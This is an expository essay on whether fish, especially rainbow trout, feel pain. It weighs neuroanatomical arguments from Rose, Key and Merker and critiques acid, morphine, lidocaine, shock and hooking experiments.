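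Evidence about trout does not apply to all fish. In stingrays, only about 1 per cent of the sensory fibres are C fibres, and a physiologist who searched the nerves of the Atlantic stingray found no receptors that responded to acid or intense heat. Two species of ray and one species of shark also lack the layer of the spinal cord that receives most nociceptive input in mammals. Lampreys, which are jawless fish, seem to have poorly developed nociception compared with their other senses, according to *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*.

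### From the nerve to the forebrain

Signals from a trout's face enter the brainstem directly, and those from the body travel up the spinal cord. *Fish welfare in a changing world*, a broad review by Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026), traces both routes through the brainstem to the cerebellum, to the region containing the thalamus, and to the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which includes the pallium.

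The most direct evidence for the last step comes from a 2005 study by Dunlop and Laming. They put electrodes into the spinal cord, cerebellum, optic tectum (a layered structure on top of the midbrain) and telencephalon of goldfish and trout, and touched the skin with a brush or jabbed it with a pin. Neurons in all four places responded. The pin produced more activity than the brush in goldfish but not in trout.

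Rose and colleagues think these recordings may be impossible to interpret. Dunlop and Laming inserted the electrodes by hand and did not check afterwards where the tips had been. It was unclear how deeply the fish were anaesthetised. The recordings did not cleanly separate one neuron from its neighbours, so they could not show that any neuron responded specifically to harm. Dunlop and Laming also used the timing of the responses to identify Aδ and C fibres, but a signal that has crossed several connections between neurons arrives late whichever type of fibre it started in.

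Nordgreen and colleagues gave electric shocks to the skin of Atlantic salmon and recorded voltage changes in the telencephalon. The Fish Site, a news outlet for fish farmers, reported that stronger shocks produced larger responses. Rose and colleagues object that a single fixed electrode can pick up activity from elsewhere in the brain, and that a stronger shock excites more touch fibres as well as more nociceptors. A later experiment on cod had the same problem, and Ludvigsen, Stenklev and colleagues (2013) called their shocks only "putatively" innocuous and noxious.

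Other researchers injected acetic acid into the jaws of trout and carp and found that the activity of many genes in the brain changed within six hours. Rose and colleagues reply that any strong stimulus might have caused these changes. They add that the same laboratory had described carp as tolerant of acid at that concentration.

These criticisms weaken the individual experiments more than the conclusion. Rose and colleagues accept from the anatomy that touch signals probably have a route to the teleost forebrain, and Rose had already written that nociceptive signals probably get there too. What the forebrain does with these signals is a more important question, and experimenters have studied it by removing or damaging parts of the forebrain.

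Goldfish and tilapia can survive without the telencephalon. They flee a small net about as nimbly as intact fish and leave a compartment just as quickly when a shock arrives. But if a light comes on before the shock, intact fish learn to leave when they see it, while fish without a telencephalon learn this more slowly or not at all. Damage to the dorsomedial area (Dm) of the pallium has a similar effect. Rey Planellas and colleagues compare Dm to the basolateral amygdala, which mammals use in learning what to fear. Lal and colleagues (2018) used a toxin gene to silence particular Dm neurons in zebrafish, and those fish also learned poorly to avoid shocks.

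A fish can escape from harm without its pallium but needs it to learn properly from harm. Rey Planellas and colleagues interpret this learning as fear, the expectation of a painful event. A sceptic could say that Dm stores a link between a light and a shock without any feeling. Lesion experiments cannot distinguish between these interpretations, because both predict that a fish without Dm will stop leaving when the light comes on.

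### The argument from the cortex

The best-known case against fish pain comes from the neuroscientist James Rose. Rose (2002), in *The Neurobehavioral Nature of Fishes and the Question of Awareness and Pain*, argues that awareness of pain in people depends on particular regions of the cerebral cortex and that fish have neither these regions nor anything equivalent. With the missing step supplied, the argument runs:

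1. People can feel pain only because certain parts of their cortex are working.
2. Any other vertebrate needs those parts, or something that does the same job, in order to feel pain.
3. Fish have neither.
4. So fish do not feel pain.

The claim that pain needs a cortex, or something that does the same job, avoids the "no brain, no pain" fallacy, but its defenders have to say what that job is. Rose says it is not fully understood why the cortex is critical for consciousness. His best guess is that the cortex matters because it is large, divided into specialised regions and very densely connected, which lets it support activity that is both varied and coordinated.

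Rose argues from people to other animals on the principle that particular abilities depend on particular structures. Echolocating bats, for example, have special areas of auditory cortex for processing echoes that other mammals lack. But Rose also mentions that some birds echolocate, and birds have no mammalian cortex. So the same ability can depend on different structures in different groups of animals.

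Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, gives a more exact account of what the cortex contributes. Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, lists the features that he thinks a vertebrate needs, either in a cortex or in some functional counterpart:

- separate regions that specialise in different kinds of sensory information;
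- maps in which neighbouring neurons deal with neighbouring parts of the body or of the visual scene;
- several layers of neurons, which receive different inputs;
- columns of neurons running across the layers, the smallest of which contain 80 to 100 cells;
- strong connections within and between regions, including connections that send signals back to where they came from.

The evidence for this list is uneven. For the returning signals, Key cites experiments in which a magnetic pulse disrupted feedback to the first visual area of the cortex, and people stopped being aware of a picture. This is direct evidence about experience, but it concerns sight. For the layers, he cites mice whose layering was disrupted by deleting a gene. The mice had neurological problems, but nobody knows whether they felt less. For the maps, he cites studies showing that heat and pinprick activate different parts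 of the human cortex. This may explain how a person tells a burn from a prick, but someone could be in pain without being able to say which it was. Rose and colleagues themselves describe the worst human pain, the slow kind, as diffuse, so it seems strange to say that feeling it requires a fine map of the body.

### Birds

Only mammals have a six-layered cortex, so if experience required one, birds would have no experience. Rose's paper appears to commit him to this conclusion, but Key does not accept it. He argues that distinct regions of a bird's pallium act like the layers of a cortex, that columns seem to run across these regions, and that the pallium contains maps and strong connections. He concludes that birds have what they need for consciousness.

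This concession makes Key's argument more reasonable, but it also makes fish harder to exclude. Layers in the ordinary sense are no longer necessary, so the question is whether a fish's pallium does similar work with a different arrangement. Research on birds gives reason for caution. Key notes that anatomists used to assign much of the bird forebrain to the subpallium, the lower part, and had to revise this. Someone who had applied his list to birds a few decades earlier would probably have concluded that they feel nothing.

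The evidence about birds is now more direct. In 2020 Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a faint mark. When the mark was so faint that the crows sometimes missed it, the later activity of neurons in the pallium matched the crow's answer more closely than the mark itself. Similar activity in monkeys and people is one of the standard signs of conscious sight. Such a recording from a fish would be much more useful than another comparison of brain layers.

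### People who lack parts of the cortex

Damage to any one "pain area" of the human cortex does not reliably remove pain. Rose and colleagues give the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, a primary role in the suffering part of pain. Yet the patient who still minded pain after losing most of the insula on both sides had also lost the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides. Key points out that electrically stimulating parts of the insula produces sensations in people. This shows that activity there can be enough to produce a sensation in an otherwise working brain, but not whether the insula is necessary.

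Defenders of the cortex argument can reply that pain depends on a network, and that this patient still had most of his cortex. Rose similarly thinks that consciousness in general survives damage outside certain regions unless the damage is very extensive. The reply is fair, but it weakens the claim, made by both Rose and Key, that pain needs specific cortical regions.

Merker cited children born with almost no cortex as evidence that the brainstem can support consciousness. They have hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. Merker spent a week with five such children and their families, and reported that the children responded to familiar people and fussed when something upset them. Rose and colleagues class the grimaces and cries of a person without a working cortex as unconscious reactions because they hold that such a person cannot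 be conscious, but that is the point in dispute.

Their view has independent support, since adults who suddenly lose the use of the whole cortex show no sign of awareness. But the signs that Rose takes from clinical neurology include following commands and communicating, and people use the cortex to do both. A test based on those signs may miss someone who is conscious but can't show it.

Merker's observations have limits too. Children with hydranencephaly often keep some remnants of cortex. Merker thought these remnants worked too poorly to explain what he saw, but it is hard to be sure. Parents may also mistake reflexes for signs of feeling. The children cannot report whether they feel anything, so, as with the trout, we have to infer it from behaviour, although the children's is much easier for people to interpret.

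### Merker's midbrain theory

At every moment an animal has to settle what to attend to, which of its needs is most urgent and what to do next, and each of these affects the others. Merker also argued that the upper brainstem brings all three together in a single model of the body in its surroundings, and that consciousness arises in this model, with the cortex supplying much of the detail. A central part of this system is the superior colliculus, a layered structure in the midbrain that combines maps of what the animal sees, hears and touches with a map of movements.

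One of Merker's main pieces of evidence is an experiment that James Sprague published in 1966. Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats then ignored everything on the opposite side. When he removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side of the brain, they responded again to things on the side they had ignored. The loss of cortex had therefore caused much of the apparent blindness by unbalancing the midbrain.

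If Merker is right, fish are good candidates for awareness, because their optic tectum is the same structure as the superior colliculus. Rey Planellas and colleagues describe the tectum as a model of the fish's own body and gaze that helps the fish plan movements. Fish also have a counterpart of the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region next to the colliculus that is important for defensive behaviour in mammals. Their review argues from parsimony that if these structures produce awareness in land vertebrates, they probably do so in fish.

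Blindsight is the hardest evidence for Merker to explain. People with blindsight have a working superior colliculus, which is part of the midbrain, and can avoid obstacles, but they say that they see nothing. If the midbrain were enough for conscious sight, they should see something. Merker's defenders can answer that damage to the visual cortex also disturbs the midbrain, as it did in Sprague's cats, or that these people have visual experience they cannot report. The second answer means no longer using people's reports as a test for feeling.

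Key also objects, arguing that the tectum lacks the feedback connections that bind information together and that it does much the same job, mainly directing attention and movement, in fish, frogs, birds and mammals. He adds that fish without a tectum still startle. This is weak evidence, because Key himself argues that a simple escape reflex can run without feeling, so its survival doesn't show where feeling would arise.

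### How the fish pallium compares

Key's case also depends on the claim that nothing in a fish's forebrain performs the functions of a cortex. The teleost forebrain is hard to compare with that of other vertebrates because its walls fold outwards during development, while theirs bulge and fold inwards, so its parts end up in unfamiliar positions. Anatomists now match regions by their connections and the genes active during development, as well as by position. Rey Planellas and colleagues report that the pallium of every vertebrate group has at least four main divisions.

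| Region of the teleost pallium | Likely mammalian counterpart | Evidence from fish |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral (Dl) | Hippocampus | Damage impairs map-like memory for places and learning across a gap in time |
| Dorsomedial (Dm) | Basolateral amygdala, perhaps other limbic areas | Damage impairs learning to avoid shocks |
| Dorsodorsal (Dd) | Neocortex, according to some anatomists | Receives visual and other sensory signals; function uncertain |

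The match with the hippocampus is the best supported. Researchers recently found place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location, in the zebrafish pallium, as in the rat hippocampus. But people who lose the hippocampus on both sides remain conscious, though they lose much of their memory, so this match adds little evidence that fish feel pain. A match with the neocortex would matter most, but anatomists dispute it.

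According to Key, sensory signals spread diffusely through the dorsal pallium of a fish, with no sign of multiple maps or repeating small circuits. Soon after his paper appeared, Trinh and colleagues injected tracers into the dorsolateral pallium of a weakly electric fish, where the neurons look randomly scattered under ordinary microscopy. They found that the connections formed overlapping layers about 60 micrometres thick, with columns running across them, and called this organisation "cryptic". Layers and columns are both on Key's list, though the finding comes from one species and from a region that resembles the hippocampus at least as much as the neocortex.

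A shared origin is also limited evidence that two brain structures do the same job. A bat's wing and a human arm share an origin, but only the wing is used for flying. In their review, Rey Planellas and colleagues describe the whole pallium as the counterpart of the mammalian cortex and infer that it could have a central role in fish pain. Elsewhere they are more cautious, acknowledging that few studies of fish pain have been replicated in other species or settings. One of them, the fisheries biologist Steven Cooke, also co-wrote the 2014 paper with Rose.

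### From a structure to an algorithm

Key has since changed the form of his argument. In *Designing Brains for Pain* (2018), he and the philosopher Deborah Brown first ask what a nervous system would have to compute to be aware of its own processing, and then ask which brains could compute it. They argue that one network must observe another. The first network processes a signal, such as the one from a burnt hand. The second receives information about that processing and builds a model that predicts what the first will do. Key and Brown identify awareness with this kind of internal prediction, and propose that several observing networks working in parallel produce richer awareness. They find suitable connections among the regions of the human cortex that deal with pain but none in octopuses and their relatives, and conclude that there is no good evidence that these animals feel pain.

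This argument is better than a list of cortical features because it explains why a structure would matter and does not privilege mammals in advance. It also means that the absence of a cortex no longer settles the question. The fish brain certainly makes predictions. According to Rey Planellas and colleagues, the tectum simulates where the body is about to be. But Key and Brown specifically require a network that predicts the brain's own processing of a harm signal. Physiologists could investigate whether the connections between Dm and the rest of the fish brain do this.

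The proposal has its own weakness, because nobody has shown that a network of this kind feels anything. An engineer could build a circuit that predicts the output of another circuit, and few people would conclude that it was in pain. Key and Brown could answer that pain requires several such networks in the right arrangement. They would then have to justify that arrangement from the human case, as Key did with the cortex.

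### What anatomists can settle

Teleost fish such as trout have nerve cells that detect damage, and signals from the body very probably reach their forebrain, so it is no longer reasonable to argue that they feel no pain because they cannot register an injury. Better recordings could show where in the pallium those signals go and whether they stay separate from touch signals. Tracing every connection in a small fish brain could show whether it contains the loops that Key thinks pain requires, or the observing networks that he and Brown describe.

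Such work would establish whether a trout meets a given theory's conditions for pain, but not whether the theory is right. Merker and Key could agree on every neural connection in a zebrafish and still disagree about whether the fish feels anything. Someone who accepts Key's theory should still think it more likely that fish feel pain if researchers found a pathway carrying harm signals to a region with cortex-like circuits, and less likely if a thorough search found none. Neither result would matter much to someone who accepts Merker's theory.

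The answer will not be the same for all 30,000 or so species of fish. Key admits that he extrapolates from a few species, and his opponents also do this.

Bacteria and protists, which have no nervous system, feel nothing if the requirements of Rose, Key or Merker hold for every organism. But Key proposes his requirements only for vertebrates, and applying them to *E. coli* means generalising from humans to an organism far more different from us than a trout is. Key and Brown's condition is easier to apply to cells because it specifies an algorithm rather than a brain region. A supporter of feeling in cells could look for one part of a cell that models and predicts the signalling of another. A receptor that merely detects a repellent and changes the cell's swimming would not meet the condition.

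## Injury and painkiller experiments on fish

Even if harm signals reach a trout's forebrain, we can't tell from anatomy alone what the trout does with them. To find out, biologists since 2003 have injured fish, given some of them painkillers and watched them for the next few hours. Most set out to show that the fish's behaviour is more than a reflex, and they have largely succeeded. But decerebrate rats also do more than reflexes, so this is weak evidence that fish feel anything. A more useful question about each result is whether a fish that felt nothing would have behaved differently.

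### Acid and venom in the lips of trout

The modern debate began with an experiment that Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle published in 2003, along with recordings from trout nerve cells. They trained rainbow trout to come to a feeding ring when a light went on. Then they anaesthetised the fish and injected dilute acetic acid into the lips of some and bee venom into the lips of others. For comparison, they injected some fish with salt water and handled others the same way but did not inject them. The comparison fish began to eat again after about 80 minutes, while those given acid or venom took nearly three hours. The fish given acid or venom also breathed faster, and some rocked from side to side while resting on the gravel. Those given acid rubbed their lips on the gravel and the tank walls.

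*Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, a review of such experiments, describes the rubbing as the result that most influenced its author's views. These trout pressed the injured part against stones, much as people rub a knocked elbow, whereas a reflex would move it away from harm.

Rose objected in *A critique of the paper* that the injections were enormous for such small fish, equivalent to about 100 millilitres in a person's lip. That is roughly right by body weight, since 0.1 millilitres in a 60-gram trout corresponds to about 115 millilitres in a 70-kilogram person. But trout injected with the same volume of salt water ate as soon as those that were only handled, so the volume cannot explain the delay in eating. The toxicity of the injections might explain some of the other effects. A poisoned fish could rock because it has trouble staying upright, and acid that leaked onto the gills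 could make it breathe faster.

Rose also asked why a trout would refuse food to protect a sore mouth and then scrape the mouth on gravel. People who knock an elbow both rub it and avoid leaning on it, so the two behaviours don't conflict. Rose's point that the venom group did not rub is harder to answer. Sneddon later suggested that different kinds of pain may produce different behaviour. This may well be true, but then a trout that doesn't rub might still be in pain, so rubbing is less useful as a sign of pain.

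Even if the acid acted through the nerves and not as a poison, the trout could have responded without feeling anything. A trout's lower brain could probably direct the rubbing, as a decerebrate rat's lower brain directs its licking. Signals from an inflamed mouth could also suppress feeding for as long as the inflammation lasts, whether or not the fish feels them.

### Morphine and other painkillers

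If a painkiller removes the effects of acid on a fish, poisoning is unlikely to have caused them. Sneddon (2003), in *The Evidence for Pain in Fish*, tested this on 25 trout in five groups of five. One group received acid in the lips, one received acid and an injection of morphine into the muscle, and one received morphine alone. The fourth group received salt water, and the fifth was only handled. The acid had a concentration of 0.1 per cent, about a fiftieth that of vinegar.

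| Measure | Acid | Acid and morphine |
|---|---|---|
| Rocking, times per minute | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Rubbing, times per minute | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Gill beats per minute (52 before injection) | about 93 | about 67 |
| Minutes before eating | about 170 | about 80 |

Trout that were not given acid did not rock or rub. Morphine did not reduce how much the trout swam, so it did not simply sedate them. Morphine also doesn't neutralise acid, so poisoning is a poor explanation of the rocking.

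The study is small, and some of its details need checking. Sneddon's reported dose works out to 3 grams of morphine per kilogram of fish. The same laboratory reports a tenth of that in a companion study, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Even the lower dose, 300 milligrams per kilogram, is far above the doses that relieve pain in rats. Sneddon also reports seven degrees of freedom for before-and-after comparisons within groups of five fish, when there should be four.

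Later experiments support the general finding. *A Novel Behavioral Fish Model of Nociception for Testing Analgesics* describes zebrafish that swam less after an injection of 5 or 10 per cent acetic acid into the lips. With the stronger acid, the drop in activity lasted an hour. Morphine reduced the drop, more so at higher doses. The opioid blocker naloxone cancelled morphine's benefit, which indicates that morphine acted through the same type of receptor as in mammals. Don Stevens, one of the experimenters, later co-wrote the sceptical 2014 paper with Rose. The two papers are consistent, because a nervous system that feels nothing can still have opioid receptors.

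Morphine can quieten nociceptors before their signals reach any part of the brain that might produce feeling. It does this partly by reducing the chemical messengers that the nerve endings release in the spinal cord. This is the main way to explain all the morphine results without assuming that fish feel anything. The evidence for feeling would be stronger if morphine needed the forebrain to work in fish, as it apparently does in rats injected with formalin. An experimenter could test this by comparing morphine's effects in trout with and without a forebrain.

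Results with other painkillers are less consistent. *The efficacy of three types of analgesic drugs in reducing pain* (2011) reports an experiment in which acid-injected trout received one of three drugs. Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that dentists use, reduced every response measured, but buprenorphine, a strong opioid, had little effect. The lidocaine result is the least informative about whether fish feel anything, because lidocaine stops nerves from carrying signals and would also abolish the responses of a fish that felt nothing.

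Researchers now often dissolve the drug in the water. According to *Pain management in zebrafish*, a 2023 report by a working group of European laboratory-animal scientists, lidocaine at 5 milligrams per litre, morphine at 48 and the anti-inflammatory drug flunixin at 8 all restored normal swimming in individual zebrafish. In groups of six, lidocaine worked when experimenters had clipped the fins of up to three fish but not when they had clipped the fins of all six. The working group suggests that the dose was too low or that the fish absorbed it too slowly. *Advancing Zebrafish (Danio rerio) Welfare Using Immersion Analgesics*, a 2025 review, counts 49 studies of painkillers in fish since 2002, so the evidence that drugs alter the responses of fish to injury extends well beyond Sneddon's 25 trout.

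Janicke Nordgreen and colleagues (2009) used heat instead of acid and found an effect that a reflex could not explain. They attached small foil heaters to goldfish and raised the temperature until the fish wriggled, stopping at a set limit to prevent burns. Some of the fish had received morphine and others salt water. Both groups wriggled at about the same temperature, so morphine had not dulled the immediate response. But back in their home tanks, the goldfish given morphine swam as usual, while the others hovered low in the water, as wary fish do.

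People given morphine can often still recognise a pain but are less bothered by it, and the goldfish results resemble this. But morphine also calms uninjured animals. Both groups of goldfish had just been handled and confined, so the drug may have eased the after-effects of that rather than of the heat. Testing goldfish that went through the same procedure with the heater off would help to tell these effects apart.

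### A distracted trout

People in pain find it hard to attend to anything else. Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003), in *Novel Object Test*, looked for the same effect in 30 trout. Trout normally avoid unfamiliar objects, so the experimenters lowered a small tower of toy bricks into each tank five times, at hourly intervals. Ten trout saw a different tower each time, ten saw an object they had already lived with for several days, and ten saw new objects after an injection of morphine. In each group, half the fish had 2 per cent acid in their lips and half had salt water.

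| Test | Time within 5 cm of object: salt water | Time within 5 cm of object: acid |
|---|---|---|
| New object | 2% | 32% |
| Familiar object | 28% | 36% |
| New object, after morphine | 11% | 13% |

Trout injected with salt water breathed faster when a new object was put in their tank. Trout injected with acid did not, but they were already breathing fast. Sneddon and colleagues concluded that the injury took up most of the trout's attention and left little for fear.

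The last row of the table is the most interesting. Morphine made the uninjured trout bolder, so if that had been its only effect, the injured trout given morphine should have stayed close to the object. They moved further away from it, as trout that had regained their normal caution would, so morphine seems to have reversed an effect of the acid. The figures are less reliable than they look, because the experimenters counted each fish's five visits as separate results, so five trout counted as 25 in the tests. Individual trout differ a good deal, so measuring a few fish repeatedly can't substitute for measuring more fish.

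A fish that feels nothing could behave in the same way, because any brain has limited capacity and a strong signal from the mouth could leave too little to process a strange object. Sneddon and colleagues themselves suggested that fish might be worse than mammals at doing two tasks at once.

*Effect of noxious stimulation upon antipredator responses and dominance status* (Ashley, Ringrose and colleagues, 2009) reports that trout with acid in their lips remained as aggressive as before when placed among unfamiliar fish. It suggests that the trout gave priority to keeping their rank over responding to the injury. Their continued aggression makes it unlikely that the acid merely weakened them. Whether they felt pain is less clear, since a trout that fights despite the acid might be suppressing its pain or have none.

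### Zebrafish that swim to a painkiller

In the best-known experiment on this question, Sneddon gave zebrafish a choice between a barren chamber and a connected one with gravel, a plant and a view of other zebrafish. The fish preferred the second chamber, and still did after an injection of acid or salt water. Sneddon then dissolved the painkiller lidocaine in the water of the barren chamber. The fish injected with salt water still preferred the other chamber, but those injected with acid now spent more than half their time in the barren one.

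The zebrafish gave up something they wanted, but only when they were injured and the drug was there. The fish injected with salt water stayed away, so lidocaine cannot have been attractive in itself. Unlike a trout that stops rubbing, these zebrafish did something that brought relief, as a person with toothache does by going to the medicine cupboard. If pain is unpleasant, an animal in pain should behave like this.

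Some non-conscious explanations remain, though, because animals can gather in a place without choosing it. Woodlice end up in damp places partly because they walk less when the air is damp, and *E. coli* moves away from repellents in a similarly undirected way. Perhaps the acid made the zebrafish restless, and a fish that happened to swim into the lidocaine calmed down and stayed.

Other findings in zebrafish count against this. Acid makes the fish swim less, and lidocaine in the water restores their normal activity. If lidocaine had the same effect here, injured fish should have stayed longer in the chamber without it and left the one with it sooner, but they did the opposite.

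Alternatively, each fish may have turned back at the doorway whenever the signal from its lips grew stronger. This requires no feeling or long memory, because the fish only has to compare the present signal with the signal a moment ago, and bacteria make similar comparisons. But numbness from lidocaine takes time to develop and to wear off. If it lasted several minutes, a fish swimming out of the drugged water would notice no difference at the doorway, and could return only by linking the place with relief it had felt, or registered, some time before. People with blindsight and numbsense lose their abilities after a delay of seconds, so making a link across minutes would go beyond what they can do. Recording each fish's path and how quickly its preference changed would help decide between these explanations.

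Sneddon described the experiment in a 2012 veterinary review, and people in the debate give it more weight than a single brief account deserves. Researchers on other animals have used stricter designs. Lame chickens offered two colours of feed, one containing a painkiller, ate more of the drugged feed than healthy chickens did, and they had to learn which colour it was. Experimenters give rats a painkiller in one chamber and later test, without any drug, which chamber the rats enter. A zebrafish that chose the painkiller chamber in this test would be acting on a memory of relief. Rey Planellas and colleagues include learned preferences for places linked to pain relief among the abilities of fish, so the rat design is a natural one to repeat with zebrafish. The memory could still be unconscious, but the result would rule out some of the simple explanations.

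### Food against shock

People put up with some pain to get something they want, and more if they want it badly. Millsopp and Laming (2008) tested whether goldfish do this too. They trained the fish to feed in one part of a tank and then gave them electric shocks there. The goldfish made fewer attempts to feed, and spent less time in the area, when the shocks were stronger. After going longer without food, they made more attempts and stayed longer.

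A fixed reflex could not produce this pattern, because the same shock affected the fish differently depending on how hungry they were. The fish must also have remembered where the shocks happened, because they stayed away from a place that looked no more dangerous than before. People who believe fish feel pain usually argue that an animal needs a common scale to weigh things as different as hunger and shock, and that feelings provide one because they can be more or less pleasant.

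A fish could weigh hunger against a remembered shock without feeling anything. Hunger might push it towards the feeding area while the memory pushes it away. The stronger push would decide where it goes, and changing the strength of either would change the result. A decerebrate rat takes in more sugar when it is hungry, so an animal can adjust some behaviour to its needs without a forebrain. *E. coli* also responds to the balance of attractive and repellent chemicals around it. If a trade-off were enough to establish feeling, we would have to conclude that bacteria feel, which most people who cite the goldfish would not accept.

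We would learn more by testing how flexibly a goldfish weighs shock against its needs. Its nervous system could contain a separate connection by which hunger weakens the avoidance of shock, but it would need further connections for other needs. A common scale would also work for needs the animal had never weighed against shock before. There is some evidence that fish weigh shock against more than hunger. In a 2006 experiment, Dunlop, Millsopp and Laming found that the presence of another fish altered how fish responded to shocks, and that trout would stay where they received mild shocks to be near a companion. One test would be to train a goldfish to weigh a certain shock against food, then see whether it weighs the same shock correctly against something new, such as warmer water. Success would be good evidence for a common scale. We would still have to argue that the scale consists of feelings,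 and that argument would again depend on people, the only animals that can report their feelings.

Electric shock is also a poor substitute for injury. It excites all kinds of nerve fibre, and muscles too, so the goldfish may have been avoiding a strange and disruptive sensation rather than pain. The same design with a heater or a chemical that mainly excites nociceptors would be more convincing.

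### Learning to avoid harm

Fish learn quickly from bad experiences. In the early 1970s Beukema found that carp became harder to catch after being hooked once. In *Investigating fear in domestic rainbow trout* (2004), Yue, Moccia and Duncan tested 13 trout individually in a two-chamber tank, plunging a dip net into whichever chamber the fish was in. The trout escaped through a doorway. They then learned to leave as soon as a light warned them that the net was coming, and they still remembered this after a week without training. The net frightened the trout but did not injure them, so this result concerns fear more than pain.

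Rey Planellas and colleagues count learning to avoid harm as evidence that fish feel pain. Rose and colleagues reply that animals without a forebrain, and even spinal cords cut off from the brain, can learn to avoid harm. They are right that such learning by itself proves little. Trout also swim away from danger without training, so the trout in the experiment learned only to do it earlier.

In 1961 Rozin and Mayer put goldfish in dangerously warm water and taught them to press a lever that let in a squirt of cold water. The goldfish kept the temperature down by pressing it. Goldfish don't naturally press levers when they are hot, and nobody has convincingly taught such an arbitrary new action to a spinal or decerebrate animal, though few have tried. The goldfish's lever pressing is therefore better evidence of feeling than rocking, rubbing or fleeing.

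### Trout that did not rock or rub

Newby and Stevens (2008) repeated the acid test on rainbow trout and saw neither rocking nor rubbing. The main difference in method was that they injected the trout while the fish were awake. Two out of eight trout lost their balance with 2 per cent acid, and seven out of eight with 5 per cent. Apart from this, the changes in swimming and breathing were similar to those in trout injected under anaesthetic, according to Eckroth, Aas-Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *Physiological and Behavioural Responses to Noxious Stimuli in the Atlantic Cod*.

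Defenders of the original result point to the lack of anaesthetic. Being caught and injected while awake is stressful, and in many animals acute stress dulls the response to injury. This explanation is reasonable, and an experimenter could test it by injecting half the trout awake and half anaesthetised in the same laboratory. It also creates a problem for the defenders, because if stress suppresses rocking and rubbing, a trout caught by an angler would seldom do either, and their absence would be little evidence of whether it was in pain.

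Other species respond to acid in their own ways. The comparisons below come mainly from Eckroth and colleagues.

| Species | Acetic acid injected | Reported changes | No change or not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow trout, anaesthetised | 0.1–2% | Faster breathing, later feeding, rocking, rubbing; less swimming in some studies | Swimming and use of cover in others |
| Rainbow trout, awake | 2–5% | Loss of balance, bursts of swimming, faster breathing | Rocking, rubbing |
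| Goldfish | 0.7% | Vigorous escape, rubbing | Faster breathing |
| Common carp | 5–10% | Rocking or rubbing | Faster breathing, swimming |
| Zebrafish | 5–10% | Less swimming, faster breathing | Rocking, rubbing |
| Atlantic cod | 0.1–2% | More time near the bottom; less time in shelter at 2% | Faster breathing than controls, rocking, rubbing |

Fish species may express pain differently, as cats and horses do. But if hovering counts as a sign of pain in cod, inactivity in zebrafish and rubbing in trout, an experimenter who measures enough behaviours in a new species will probably find one that changes. Browman and Skiftesvik, two fisheries scientists critical of this research, say that researchers on fish welfare form hypotheses after seeing the results and under-report negative findings. Experimenters could reduce the risk of picking a behaviour after the fact by identifying a possible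 sign of pain in one group of fish and then testing for it in another.

### Hooks

Eckroth and colleagues divided 42 young cod into six groups and treated their lips under anaesthetic. Four groups received a weak or strong dose of either acetic acid or capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn. One group received salt water, and one had a fishing hook through the lip for the whole two hours of observation. Half an hour after the injection, cod injected with salt water spent 57 per cent of their time in a shelter tube and 2 per cent hovering near the bottom. Cod injected with 2 per cent acetic acid spent 2 per cent of their time in the shelter and 48 per cent hovering. The strong dose of capsaicin had a similar but smaller effect.

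Five of the seven hooked cod had bouts of rapid head-shaking, each lasting a second or two, but the group otherwise behaved like the cod given salt water. After two hours, stress hormone levels and blood chemistry did not differ between any of the groups. Cod eat crabs, mussels and brittle stars, so the experimenters think the fish's mouths may be hardened to sharp objects. They also point out that a real angler pulls on the line, exhausts the fish and lifts it into the air, none of which happened here.

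Other studies of hooks had similar results. Pullen and colleagues (2017) left lures in the mouths of northern pike and found little effect on their physiology or behaviour. Hlina and colleagues (2021) found that bluegill, a small North American sunfish, behaved differently from unhooked fish if the hook was still in their mouth, but not if they had only the wound. Rose and colleagues add that fish often feed and swim normally soon after surgery, such as operations to implant tracking tags.

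These findings are good evidence that a hook wound alone does not greatly disturb some fish, but weaker evidence that it does not hurt them. With seven fish in a group, an experimenter would miss any moderate effect, and a prey species may gain from hiding its injuries. People, too, sometimes keep going after severe wounds and report no pain until later. Still, those who count changed behaviour after acid injections as evidence that fish feel pain should accept unchanged behaviour after hooking as weaker evidence that hooks do not cause much pain. The hooking and injection results are compatible, because a clean puncture is a different injury from acid or capsaicin under the skin, and strong doses of both chemicals killed tissue in the cod's lips within days.

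### Emotional fever

When a mammal is frightened, its body temperature rises. Some biologists call this emotional fever and connect it with consciousness. A fish cannot warm itself much, but it can swim to warmer water. Cabanac and Laberge reported in 1998 that goldfish did this after injections of substances that cause fever, but not after handling.

Rey and colleagues (2015) tested 72 zebrafish in a tank with connected compartments ranging from 18°C to 35°C. They held half the fish in a net for 15 minutes and left the others alone. The undisturbed fish mostly stayed at around 28°C, while the netted fish spent more time in warmer compartments, which raised their body temperature by 2 to 4°C. The researchers took this as a sign that fish have some degree of consciousness.

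Key and others answered that a preference for warmth is not an emotion. A disturbed fish that swims more will also enter compartments it usually avoids more often. Jones and colleagues (2019) then ran a similar test on zebrafish and found no sign that stressed fish sought warmer water. Unless the result is replicated, emotional fever should count for very little as evidence that fish feel. Even a reliable effect would be weak evidence, because a stress hormone could change the temperature a fish prefers without any emotion.

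### The "sentience denial" exchange

By 2018 each side was accusing the other of bad science. In *Fish sentience denial: Muddying the waters*, Sneddon and nine colleagues argued that a small group of critics dismissed or misrepresented a large body of experiments and held fish to a higher standard of evidence than other animals. Diggles and Browman replied that what Sneddon called denial was organised scepticism, the scientific duty to doubt a claim until the evidence is strong. Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues expanded this reply in *Reasons to be skeptical about sentience and pain in fishes* (2023). Several countries now include fish in their welfare laws, and the sceptics want such laws to use validated measures, such as growth, health and survival, rather than inferred feelings. *Debating Fish Pain*, by Arlinghaus, Cooke and colleagues, discusses Germany, where the assumption that fish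 feel pain has led to court cases about angling since the 1980s, at first over fishing competitions.

The sceptics are right that many of the groups contained only five to eight fish, that the signs of pain differ between laboratories and species, and that few of the results have been repeated. They are also right to criticise Sneddon's 2003 papers for treating behaviour too complex to be a reflex as meeting the criteria for pain. Decerebrate rats also show such behaviour, so it is not enough to establish pain.

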